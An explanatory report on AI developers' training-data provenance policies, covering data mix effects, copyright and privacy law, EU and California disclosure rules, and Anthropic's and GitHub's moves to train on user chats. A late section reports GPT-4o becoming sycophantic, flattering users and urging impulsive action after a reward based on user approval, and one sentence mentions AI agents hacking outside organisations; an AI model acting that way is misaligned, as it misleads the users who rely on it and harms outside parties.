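# Data provenance policies at AI companies and their costs and benefits for capability and safety

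## What a data provenance policy decides

A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude, learns from text that people mostly wrote for other reasons. A data provenance policy is a company's rules on which data sources it may use, for what purpose, and with what permission. Some rules come from law or contracts. The company chooses the others and can reverse them.

Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, the first and largest, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of text, and picks up grammar and facts in the process. Developers measure the text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and Meta says it usually pretrains its models on trillions of them. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, compares a model that has only been pretrained to a sophisticated autocomplete. Post-training then uses examples, ratings or rewards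 to shape how the model answers and to make it follow instructions.

### Sources and uses

AI companies get text in three main ways. User data is what people type into the company's own products, along with the replies they get. Scraped data is what automated programs called crawlers copy from web pages. Bought or licensed data includes material such as news archives and printed books. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* has nearly the same division, but it groups human trainers and researchers with users. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which contains the form on which developers must summarise their training data for the EU, adds a heading for synthetic data, meaning text that an AI model generated. The question of where text came from still applies to synthetic data, because the model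 that generated it also learned from somebody's text.

Each route involves a different supplier of data. A chat user has accepted terms of service and may have typed in something private. The owner of a scraped website has usually agreed to nothing. A publisher that sells a licence has named a price and can set limits in the contract.

A company's policy has to settle what staff may do with a text once the company holds it. They could use it for pretraining or post-training, both of which change the model. Safety evaluation measures how a model behaves, for instance how often it gives harmful answers, and can draw on production traffic, the real conversations that people have with a released model. Misuse monitoring searches that traffic for people who use the model for harm, such as committing fraud or breaking into computers. Evaluation and monitoring don't need to change the model, but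 they do require a person or a program to examine the text, and often require the company to keep it for a while.

A promise about one use of data does not cover storage or other uses. According to OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, the company does not use a temporary chat to improve its models as long as the chat stays temporary, but it may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

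### Fewer tokens, or a different mix

Leaving data out can change a model by reducing the number of tokens it learns from or by changing the mix of text it learns from. The mix changes whenever the excluded text is unlike the rest.

Suppose that news makes up 4 percent of a collection, that publishers withdraw 45 percent of the news, and that the collection as a whole loses 5 percent of its tokens. The new share of news is 0.04 × 0.55 / 0.95, or about 2.3 percent, which is more than 40 percent lower than before. In general, the new share of any kind of text is s(1 − r)/(1 − R), where s is its original share, r is the fraction of it withdrawn, and R is the fraction of the whole collection withdrawn. A developer can probably find enough other web pages to replace the lost tokens, but shopping pages, for example, will not replace the news.

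*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) audited 14,000 web domains that supply three public training collections. In the year to April 2024, full restrictions on crawling came to cover about 5 percent of all tokens in one collection, C4, and at least 28 percent of the tokens from its largest and best-maintained sources. Among the biggest sites across all three collections, nearly 45 percent of news tokens were fully restricted, up from 3 percent a year earlier. Longpre and colleagues expected that crawls obeying the restrictions would shift away from news, forums and social media, and towards online shops and organisations' websites. Their totals overstate what any one company loses, because they counted a site as restricted if it blocked any one of several crawlers. For C4's largest sources, OpenAI faced restrictions on 25.9 percent of tokens and Meta on 4.1 percent.

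Blocking was still uneven a year and a half later. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 10.6 percent of the million most visited websites, and a quarter of the top thousand, fully blocked GPTBot, the crawler that collects training text for OpenAI. Among news outlets, 55.4 percent of those with a high rating for factual reporting blocked it, compared with 3.7 percent of those with a low one. They also compared two releases of FineWeb, a cleaned collection of English web text, and found that the share of tokens from the highly rated outlets had fallen from 0.46 percent in 2020 to 0.26 percent in 2025. Two snapshots cannot prove that blocking caused the decline. But the share of FineWeb that a scoring model rated as educational grew, from an average of 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since.

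Experiments suggest that shifts of a few percent in the training data can matter to the finished model. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) tested mixing music text into ordinary pretraining text at shares from 0 to 10 percent, and measured how well the model then predicted music text it had not seen. In runs of under 30 billion tokens, the 10 percent share worked best. In runs of 200 billion tokens, the best share was between 2 and 5 percent, because at higher shares the model repeated the same limited supply so often that it began to overfit, that is, to learn those particular texts at the expense of the subject. At every run length, a well-chosen small share worked better than none. Because of overfitting, a developer that excludes most of its text on a subject cannot fully make up the loss by repeating the remainder.

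Behaviour may be even more sensitive than knowledge to small changes in training data. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied what models read about AI and measured how often they chose misaligned actions, roughly those their developers and users would not want. On one set of questions, the ordinary model chose such actions 45 percent of the time. Synthetic documents about badly behaved AI systems, which made up about 1 percent of the tokens, raised the rate to 51 percent, while a similar quantity about well-behaved systems cut it to 9 percent. These documents bore directly on the behaviour being tested, so an arbitrary 1 percent of the web would probably have less effect.

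Developers put effort into the mix for this reason. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a tool that trains many stand-in models, each on different proportions of the available datasets. The tool fits a formula that predicts each group of capabilities from those proportions, then searches for the best combination. A provenance policy applies before any of these steps. It sets a forbidden source's share to zero, so the search can only adjust the shares of the others.

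### Why companies exclude data, and why they want it

Privacy is the most familiar reason to leave data out. People tell chatbots about their illnesses and debts, and a model may repeat passages that appear many times in its training data, which is one reason OpenAI removes duplicates. Copyright gives authors and publishers a claim over much of what companies scrape or buy. Contracts matter most for business customers, whose data OpenAI does not train on by default. Safety exclusions depend on content and have little to do with ownership. Developers filter out hate speech, for example, and some also try to remove dangerous technical knowledge. The last reason is reputation, which covers lawful uses that customers would resent.

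One text can raise several of these concerns at once. A forum post about an illness may be both personal data and a copyrighted work, and permission under one set of rules does not give permission under the other. The OECD's *From scraping to ethical sharing* notes that training data falls under separate regimes for copyright, personal data, trade secrets and government data, each with its own constraints.

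The plainest argument for including data is that it makes models more capable. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves through further training on the conversations people have with it. Another argument is coverage. A company that relies on the web alone will have little text in most languages, because about half of the million most visited websites are mainly in English, and Japanese is next at 6.2 percent. Longpre and colleagues also found that substantial parts of the web collections did not match the tasks people bring to chatbots, which chats do record.

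A rule that protects users' privacy can also make it harder to protect other people from those users. Programs that detect abuse work better if their builders have seen real abuse. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) adds that some serious risks may show only across several interactions, which makes them hard to catch for a system that looks at each exchange alone. The size of this effect depends on the technical design, which companies are still working on.

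### The rules behind the policies

Robots.txt, a method Martijn Koster devised in 1994, is a file in which a website lists the paths that a named crawler may or may not copy. A site that wants to keep its text out of OpenAI's training crawl names GPTBot and disallows "/", which stands for the whole site. *RFC 9309*, the technical standard for the file by Koster, Illyes and colleagues, says that crawlers "are requested to honor" these rules and that the rules are "not a form of access authorization", so compliance is voluntary. The rules also cover only the named crawler's access to a page, not other ways of obtaining its text. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti point out that a page closed to GPTBot may still enter training if a chatbot fetches it at a user's request and the company then trains on the chat.

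Under opt-in, a company uses a person's data only if they agree, while under opt-out it uses the data unless they object. Many people never change the setting, so the default has a large effect on how much data the company can use. Robots.txt is an opt-out because a crawler may take everything from a site if no rule in the site's file applies to that crawler. Either arrangement can have exceptions. For example, the help-centre version of *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that OpenAI may train on an entire conversation if a person who has opted out rates an answer in it with a thumbs up or down.

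Fair use is the US copyright defence that permits some unlicensed uses. In the U.S. Code's *Limitations on exclusive rights*, Congress listed four factors for courts to consider:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the copyrighted work
- how much of the work the user took, and how substantial that part was
- the effect on the potential market for the work, or on its value

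The House report on the statute gives no general definition of fair use and leaves each case to be decided on its own facts. A company that trains on unlicensed books therefore cannot be sure of its legal position until a court has ruled on a similar case.

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, requires a company to have a legal basis before it uses personal data. One basis is consent. Another is legitimate interests, which allows processing without consent if the company passes a three-step test. The European Data Protection Board, whose task is to keep the application of the law consistent across Europe, explained the test for AI models in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). First, the company must identify an interest that is lawful, clearly stated and real. Second, it must show that the processing is necessary and that no less intrusive method would achieve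 the same end. Third, the rights and interests of the people concerned must not override the company's interest. This balancing test takes into account what those people could reasonably expect, which depends partly on whether they had made the information public. The opinion also leaves open the possibility that unlawful training makes later use of the model unlawful, if the model still contains personal data.

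EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, which *Directive (EU) 2019/790* (2019) defines as automated analysis of digital text and data to generate information such as patterns and trends. Article 4 permits copying for this purpose if the work is lawfully accessible. This includes copying for commercial purposes, as Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains. But the exception does not apply where rightholders have expressly reserved their rights, which they can do for online content by machine-readable means. A line in robots.txt could plausibly count as such a reservation. If it does, a request that crawlers can choose to follow under the technical standard would have legal force in the EU.

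### Four questions for any decision about data

The effect on capability is a natural first thing to assess when a company, court or lawmaker restricts a source of data or lifts a restriction. Results for individual tasks and languages are more useful than an average over many tests, which can hide lost ability in one subject.

A data provenance policy also affects how representative a company's safety evidence is. A sample of conversations is representative when its mix of users, topics and languages matches the model's real use. If a company studies only chats that users agreed to share, and lawyers and therapists refuse more often than students, it will know rather little about how its model handles confidential cases, even if it collects millions of chats.

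Legal exposure includes lawsuits, fines, orders from regulators, and the burden of not knowing which of these will come. A restriction usually lowers this exposure, and a licence can too, for a fee.

Trust, the hardest of the four to measure, concerns whether users, customers and publishers believe what the company tells them about their data and keep supplying it. Users who feel deceived can turn off data sharing or leave, and publishers can block the crawler, so a loss of trust may eventually change the training mix too.

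## What developers disclose about their training data

Users, publishers and regulators learn about data provenance policies mainly from documents the companies write themselves. For years, these were privacy policies. Since August 2025, EU law has also required developers to publish a summary of their training data, and California law has done the same since January 2026. The leading developers' summaries under both laws are very general.

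### Six companies' privacy policies

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, studied the policies behind six American chatbots: Amazon's Nova, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's ChatGPT. By some estimates these companies hold nearly 90 percent of the US chatbot market. The researchers started from each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to narrower policies. They then opened an account with each chatbot and collected the documents they found during sign-up and in the settings, for a total of 28. They tagged each passage by hand with the practice it described, and a second team member reviewed every tag. Most of the tags came from the CCPA, California's consumer privacy law.

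All six companies appeared to train on consumer chats by default. Anthropic had been the exception until it replaced its opt-in with an opt-out in September 2025, a change the study takes into account. The evidence on Amazon is thinner because its written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers had to rely on a notice inside Nova. OpenAI and Microsoft described how to opt out, while Meta gave no clear way to do so. The study is inconsistent about Google, since its text groups Google with Meta but its summary table lists an opt-out for Google.

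The two companies with more recent documents still had this default in late 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on what individuals do in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool, subject to their settings. Anthropic's privacy policy, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to such documents, also lets users opt out. The opt-out does not cover chats flagged for safety review or material that users report to the company, so some chats from people who opted out are still used for training.

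King and colleagues found that Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Google kept chats for 18 months by default, which users could change to 3 or 36 months, but it kept chats that human reviewers had read for three years. Anthropic's new terms let it keep chats for 30 days if users opted out of training and five years if they didn't. All six companies seemed to keep some chats indefinitely for safety investigations or quality checks.

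Companies varied more in how they handled children's data. Anthropic accepted no users under 18, though it did not verify ages at sign-up. Microsoft accepted teenagers but did not train on the chats of signed-in minors, and Google trained on teenagers' chats only if they opted in. OpenAI, Meta and Amazon did not say how they treated minors' chats, and the researchers inferred that these companies probably trained on them as they did on other users' chats. That inference is weak because it rests on the companies' silence, though the silence does suggest that a parent would have had trouble finding out.

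Microsoft was at first the only developer to describe removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training. OpenAI has since said, in its GPT-6 Astra summary, that it uses "advanced data filtering processes" to reduce personal information, but it gives no figure for how much gets through. Anthropic describes training Claude not to repeat personal data that it happened to learn. King and colleagues point out that the story someone tells in a chat can identify them even with the name removed, a problem neither method fully solves.

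The findings on retention and children's data describe terms from 2025. Companies revise their terms often, and several did so during the study. Even specialists struggle to keep up, since OpenAI's rules alone were spread over six documents. Most companies email customers about large changes to the main policy but not about changes to the narrower policies, which contain many of the details on training.

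### California's AB 2013

California's AB 2013 applies to generative AI systems released since 2022 and offered to Californians, whether or not they pay. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of the training datasets on its website. The statute, reproduced in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 3111*, lists twelve things the summary has to cover:

1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets serve the system's purpose
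3. the number of data points, for which general ranges are enough
4. the types of data points
5. whether copyright, trademark or patent protects any of the data
6. whether the developer bought or licensed the datasets
7. whether they include personal information
8. whether they include aggregate consumer information, meaning data about groups of consumers with identities removed
9. whether the developer cleaned or modified the data, and why
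10. the period of collection, and whether it continues
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data

California's AB 2013 does not define "high-level." Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) pointed out before the law took effect that it also has no compliance mechanism and no provision on trade secrets.

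OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long. OpenAI lists public data, data from partners, data from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, but names no specific sources or owners. It gives the size as "trillions of tokens" and says the data may include copyrighted works and personal information. OpenAI began collecting the data in about 2018, still collects it, and first used the datasets in 2021. The summary covers all OpenAI systems together, so a reader can't tell whether two models were trained on different data.

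Goodwin, another law firm, compared the two filings in *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026) and described Anthropic's as more structured. But Anthropic's is no more useful to someone looking for a particular dataset. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) reported that both companies stopped well short of identifying particular datasets. Goodwin expects other developers to copy these early filings. If they do, the two companies may have settled what "high-level" means in practice before any court or regulator does.

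xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, went to court instead. It sued California's attorney general in December 2025, and IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* describes claims under the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments. Roughly, xAI argues that the law compels speech, takes property without compensation and is too vague to follow. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case proceeds. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* explains that xAI had standing to sue because the state would not rule out enforcing the law against it, but that its property claim was too abstract. The judge did see "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, as MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) reported. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, where the Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia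 University, filed a brief on the state's side in July 2026, described in Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026). The refusal left the law in force during the appeal.

### The EU's form

The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose AI model, one that can perform many kinds of task, to publish a summary of the model's training data. The European Commission's template for the summary covers all training from pretraining to post-training, and requires more detail about some data sources than others.

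Developers must name any public dataset that exceeds 3 percent of the public data they used in the same medium, such as text or images. For pages they crawled themselves, they must identify the crawler, describe its behaviour and list the top 10 percent of domain names by amount of content. Smaller companies list the top 5 percent or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. For licensed data, developers only tick yes or no and note the medium. They must name other private datasets only if their use is already public knowledge. They also state which of their products supplied user data and which models generated synthetic data. They report the total amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the highest of which is "more than 10 trillion tokens".

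The template does not require developers to disclose the mix of sources, so outsiders cannot calculate how much news or medical text a model lost when publishers withdrew. In the *Alignment Pretraining* experiments, documents that made up about 1 percent of a model's tokens substantially changed its behaviour, but a public dataset of that size could go unnamed under the 3 percent threshold. Open Future, a European think tank, had proposed requiring exact figures for size and composition, and complained in *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* that the Commission settled for broad ranges.

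OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra completes the Commission's form but discloses little. OpenAI ticked the top range for text and named one public dataset, Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The template asks for domain names, but OpenAI gave categories such as "legal and government resources" and "region-specific portals". The Commission's wording gave OpenAI some justification, since the form asks for a list of domains but the explanatory notice describes a summary in "narrative form". The template offers only yes and no for licensed data, but OpenAI added a third box marked "Other" and wrote about partnerships that may include access to archives.

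OpenAI ticked "No" for training on user interactions with GPT-6 Astra itself and "Yes" for training on interactions with its other products, including ChatGPT. Both answers can be true, because the public had not yet used GPT-6 Astra when OpenAI trained it. But a reader who stopped at the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI had not trained the model on users' chats.

### The code of practice

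The AI Act separately requires developers to have a policy for complying with copyright law. Developers can show compliance by signing the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Under its copyright chapter, signatories agree to crawl only content they can lawfully access, to exclude websites that authorities recognise as persistent infringers, and to obey robots.txt. They also agree to reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works, and to give rightholders a way to submit complaints. Although robots.txt is only a request, a signatory that ignores it breaks a commitment to a regulator.

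Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta declined to sign in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The legal duties in the AI Act still apply to both companies.

### What enforcement has changed

The duty to publish summaries began in August 2025, but the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, could not enforce it until 2 August 2026. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, an article in Tech Policy Press, reported in March 2026 that OpenAI, Google and xAI had published no summary. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July, three days before enforcement began and more than seven months after the model's release.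 OpenAI published its summary for GPT-6 Astra in September, a day before releasing the model. The prospect of fines, which can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, seems to have prompted these disclosures.

It had less effect on the quality of the summaries. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which grades them, had found 39 by the first week of enforcement, according to its *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). No provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Most providers that used Common Crawl did not say which version. Each version holds different pages, so publishers cannot look up whether theirs were included. Some summaries were also hard to find because the companies kept them apart from the rest of their model documentation.

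By December, AIAL's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. GPT-6 Astra scored C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and Anthropic's Claude models did about as well. Smaller developers, such as the French company Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative, got the top grades. The grades are AIAL's own judgements on its own scale, but anyone can check its main complaint by looking for a domain name in a summary.

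The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. More than 30 companies received them, and Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* lists copyright among the subjects. The Office has described "technical compliance dialogues" as its preferred first step, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), so a long exchange of letters is more likely than a quick penalty. No fine over a training summary had become public by early December. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covered an EU investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic in October, but that investigation concerns AI agents that hacked outside organisations.

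### Current policies compared

Each cell in the table gives the date of its evidence. Most entries for Google, Meta and Microsoft come from King and colleagues and may be out of date. King and colleagues described the exclusion of business data as a general pattern but quoted only OpenAI's terms, so "typically excludes" is less certain than the other entries.

| Developer | Consumer chats | Business data | Web opt-outs | Licensed data |
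|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Trains unless user opts out (Sept. 2026) | Excludes unless organisation opts in (May 2025) | GPTBot follows robots.txt (Sept. 2026) | Partnerships, some with access to archives (Sept. 2026) |
| Anthropic | Trains unless user opts out, with exceptions (since Sept. 2025) | Typically excludes (May 2025) | ClaudeBot follows robots.txt (2025) | Yes (May 2025) |
| Google | Trains by default (May 2025) | Typically excludes (May 2025) | Google-Extended setting in robots.txt (since Sept. 2023) | Policies silent; press reported a Reddit deal (May 2025) |
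| Meta | Trains by default, no clear opt-out (May 2025) | Typically excludes (May 2025) | Sites can name its crawler in robots.txt (2024) | Yes (May 2025) |
| Microsoft | Trains unless user opts out (May 2025) | Typically excludes (May 2025) | Page tags can limit use in training (since Sept. 2023) | Not specified (May 2025) |
| Apple | Does not train on user data (July 2024) | Does not train on user data (July 2024) | Publishers can opt out (July 2024) | Yes (July 2024) |
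| xAI | Trains unless user opts out (2025) | Excludes unless customer agrees (2025) | No commitment under the EU code (2025) | Owns X, whose terms let it use posts (2026) |

Companies generally exclude business customers' chats from training by default, while consumers have to opt out. King and colleagues call this a two-tier system. It skews what the companies learn, because the chats available for training come disproportionately from consumers.

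### What an outsider can check

A website owner can test one of these promises directly by blocking GPTBot and then checking the site's access records for further visits from the internet addresses OpenAI publishes for the crawler. The records won't show whether OpenAI obtained the same text through Common Crawl or a partner. OpenAI says it also applies GPTBot's robots.txt rules to public datasets, where they are available, but the owner can't verify this.

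Outsiders can also compare a company's statements with each other. OpenAI stated in its California disclosure that it began collecting data in about 2018, but its EU summary dates its crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded. Neither document explains the difference, though the earlier date may refer to old pages that OpenAI obtained later.

Chat users have even less to go on, because nobody outside the company can confirm that it left a particular conversation out of training or that its filters removed a name. The summaries also omit how many people opt out, which would help in judging whether the remaining chats are representative. Researchers at UCLA and USC tried to use their legal right of access by asking companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft for the personal data they held. None of the replies addressed the request for training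 data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

Zhang, Meinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, compare such rules to nutrition labels and argue that lawmakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work. The comparison helps show a weakness of the EU form, since a shopper can act on the amount of salt listed on a soup label, but "general web content" is too vague for a novelist to do much with.

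The companies' main reply is that the details are trade secrets. xAI told the California court that its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public" and that developers spend a great deal of time and money finding good data, according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The argument has some merit, since a rival that knew the proportions of each source would get the results of a developer's experiments without having to run them. The Commission accepted this point when it left the proportions out of its template. The judge in California found xAI's version less persuasive because it rested on "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, according to the order quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

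The argument is weaker for a list of public websites, which competitors can crawl for themselves, though a ranking by size would still reveal something about a developer's priorities. It is weakest against a rule that lets rightholders ask about their own work, since each answer reveals little. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer such questions about individual domains. OpenAI's representative urged California lawmakers not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works were in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). Legal exposure probably matters here as much as competition, because confirming that a developer used someone's book also provides evidence for a lawsuit.

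The well-graded summaries from Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative show that detailed disclosure is feasible, but OpenAI and Google would risk more by disclosing as much, because they have more to lose to competitors and more rightholders who might sue. Confidential inspection would avoid much of the trade-secret problem, and the AI Office can already demand developers' internal documents. But under the AI Act, the office does not check whether a developer used a particular work, so an author who wants to know whether their book was used may still have to go to court.

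## Anthropic's decision to train on consumer chats

Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (28 August 2025) announced the switch from opt-in to opt-out for training on Claude's consumer chats. The company said the change would improve detection of harmful content and Claude's skills, but it gave no figures for either.

### What changed

Under the old terms, Anthropic trained on a consumer's chat only if the person had agreed or submitted it as feedback, or if the company's safety systems had flagged it. The new terms added a setting that lets Anthropic train on all of a person's new chats and coding sessions. New users choose at sign-up. Existing users saw a pop-up with the setting already switched on. MacRumors' *Anthropic Will Now Train Claude on Your Chats* (2025) explained that they had to uncheck "You can help improve Claude" to keep their chats out of training.

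Anthropic first gave existing users until 28 September to decide, then extended the deadline to 8 October. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* records the new date but does not explain the change. After the deadline, users had to make a choice to continue using Claude.

The terms cover the Free, Pro and Max plans, including Claude Code, the company's coding tool, when used from those accounts. They exempt Claude for Work, the government and education versions, and the API, through which other companies build Claude into their own software. Those customers have separate contracts with their own retention rules.

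Leaving the setting on also extends data retention from 30 days to five years. heise online's *Opt-out required* reported the company's explanation that models released today began development 18 to 24 months ago and that consistent data over longer periods makes a model's behaviour more stable. The development cycle accounts for about two of the five years. The need for consistency may account for the rest, but it would justify ten years equally well.

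The new terms applied to old chats only if the user resumed them. Someone who reopened a 2024 conversation to ask one more question may therefore have let Anthropic train on things they wrote when it was promising not to. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training. Switching off the training setting does the same for all stored chats, but Anthropic says the data stays in models it has already trained and in training runs it has already started.

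Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* says that the company separates chats from the user's ID before using them and filters or obscures sensitive data. The new terms kept the exception for flagged chats, which lets Anthropic use them to train the models that its Safeguards team uses to detect violations.

### The safety rationale

Under the exception for flagged chats, Anthropic could already train its detection systems on those chats. This complicates its first argument, that users who took part would help make the systems more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. The new terms help with this only to the extent that unflagged chats improve the systems further.

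Ordinary chats probably do add something that flagged chats don't. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 chats are harmful, and that a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of the harmless ones. Anthropic would then have 1,089 flagged chats, 999 of them harmless. Reviewers could label the flagged chats and use them to reduce false alarms, as the old terms allowed. The 10 harmful chats that the classifier missed would be among the other 98,911. If a classifier is trained only on what an earlier version flagged, its training data will include few examples of what that version missed, so access to ordinary chats could help to fill that gap.

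These numbers are invented, and Anthropic has given no real ones. It did not say how many harmful chats its classifiers missed before the change, or how much they had improved in any trial with volunteers' data. Even with permission to look, finding 10 chats among nearly 99,000 is difficult. Users planning fraud also have more reason than most to switch the setting off, which would leave too few of the cases that matter most in the new data.

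Anthropic also uses one setting for both purposes. A user who is willing to share chats to help catch scammers, but not to help build a more capable model, can't allow one use without the other. If many people object only to the second use, the company loses safety data they would have shared. Some safety work, such as using past chats to forecast how a new model will behave, needs no training.

### The skills rationale, and Copilot's evidence

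The second argument was that chats and coding sessions would help future models improve at coding, analysis and reasoning. The argument is most convincing for coding. When a programmer runs Claude's code, sees it fail and comes back with the error message, they produce a realistic problem and a correction, and web pages contain few complete records of that kind. But the announcement again included no measurements.

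GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting subsidiary, gave slightly more evidence of the benefits than Anthropic when it made a similar change. Since 24 April 2026, it has trained on data from the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans of Copilot, its coding assistant, unless users opt out. Like Anthropic, it exempts business and enterprise plans. GitHub said it had spent the past year adding data from Microsoft employees to its training, and that this had brought "meaningful improvements, including increased acceptance rates in multiple languages." The acceptance rate is the share of Copilot's suggestions that programmers keep.

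GitHub at least reported a trial, and the result points in the expected direction, but the evidence is thin. GitHub did not say how large the increase was, which languages it covered or whose acceptance rates it measured. If it measured those of Microsoft employees, Copilot may just have learned how Microsoft's programmers write code. GitHub's inference that data from the public would improve the product for a wider range of uses is plausible, but a trial on one company's staff can't confirm it. Programmers also accept code that later proves faulty, so a higher acceptance rate does not prove that the suggestions were better.

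Copilot's terms cover more than chats. The data includes the code around the cursor, file names, the structure of a project and how a user moves through it. GitHub says it does not train on private projects "at rest", meaning in storage, but it may train on the parts Copilot processes while someone is working. Over months, those parts could add up to much of the project. According to GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, the company may also share the data with Microsoft and other affiliates, which must respect the user's opt-out.

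GitHub kept users opted out if they had previously refused to let it collect data for product improvements. Institutions still have reason to steer their staff away from the consumer plans. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars personal plans for university code unless the user has disabled training and obtained written approval. Rules like this make hobbyists and freelancers an even larger share of GitHub's sample.

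### When users' approval is the reward

Accepted suggestions and thumbs-up ratings are both signs of approval, and a model trained on approval may learn to get it in ways other than being right. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, made it sycophantic. Besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

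The cause was in the last stage of post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a prompt, reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, safety and helpfulness, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

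A simplified example shows how that can happen even if the ratings are mostly sensible. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9, and the total reward is a weighted average of the two signals. If approval has a weight of 0.1, the honest answer gets the higher reward, 0.77 to 0.63. If approval has a weight of 0.4, the flattering answer does, 0.72 to 0.68. Training starts to favor the flattering answer once the weight passes one third, even though the ratings of both answers stay the same.

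OpenAI did not publish its weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The same update also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. OpenAI thought that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they may have contributed to the sycophancy. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases. The episode is therefore good evidence that ratings can contribute to sycophancy, but weaker evidence of how much they contribute alone.

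The checks before release missed the problem for a related reason. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users. People liked the new model, but the test measured approval, which the new reward signal had encouraged, so a model that had learned to please would pass. OpenAI's other automated tests also looked good, but none of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, which it later called "the wrong call."

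Real conversations had helped cause the fault, and they also helped reveal it within days. OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April, monitored early usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also learned from these conversations that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, which made flattery more dangerous than the company had assumed.

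OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, and to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour even when users seem to like the model. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with flattery that people tire of, but it may do less for a user who is happy for months with a chatbot that agrees with everything.

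The risk depends on how Anthropic uses the chats, which its terms do not specify. If it uses users' reactions as a reward, the GPT-4o problem could recur. The risk is much smaller if the chats only supply realistic questions and something other than user approval scores the answers. Permission to use more chats doesn't reduce the risk in either case, because a larger set of ratings has the same bias as a small one.

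### The consent screen

Most of the criticism of Anthropic concerned how it asked users for consent. The Decoder's *Anthropic uses a questionable dark pattern to obtain user consent* described a large black "Accept" button above a small switch that was easy to miss, with a faint "Not now" beside it. A dark pattern is a design that steers people towards a choice they might not otherwise make. A user who pressed "Accept" just to dismiss a notice about new terms also agreed to training and to five years of storage.

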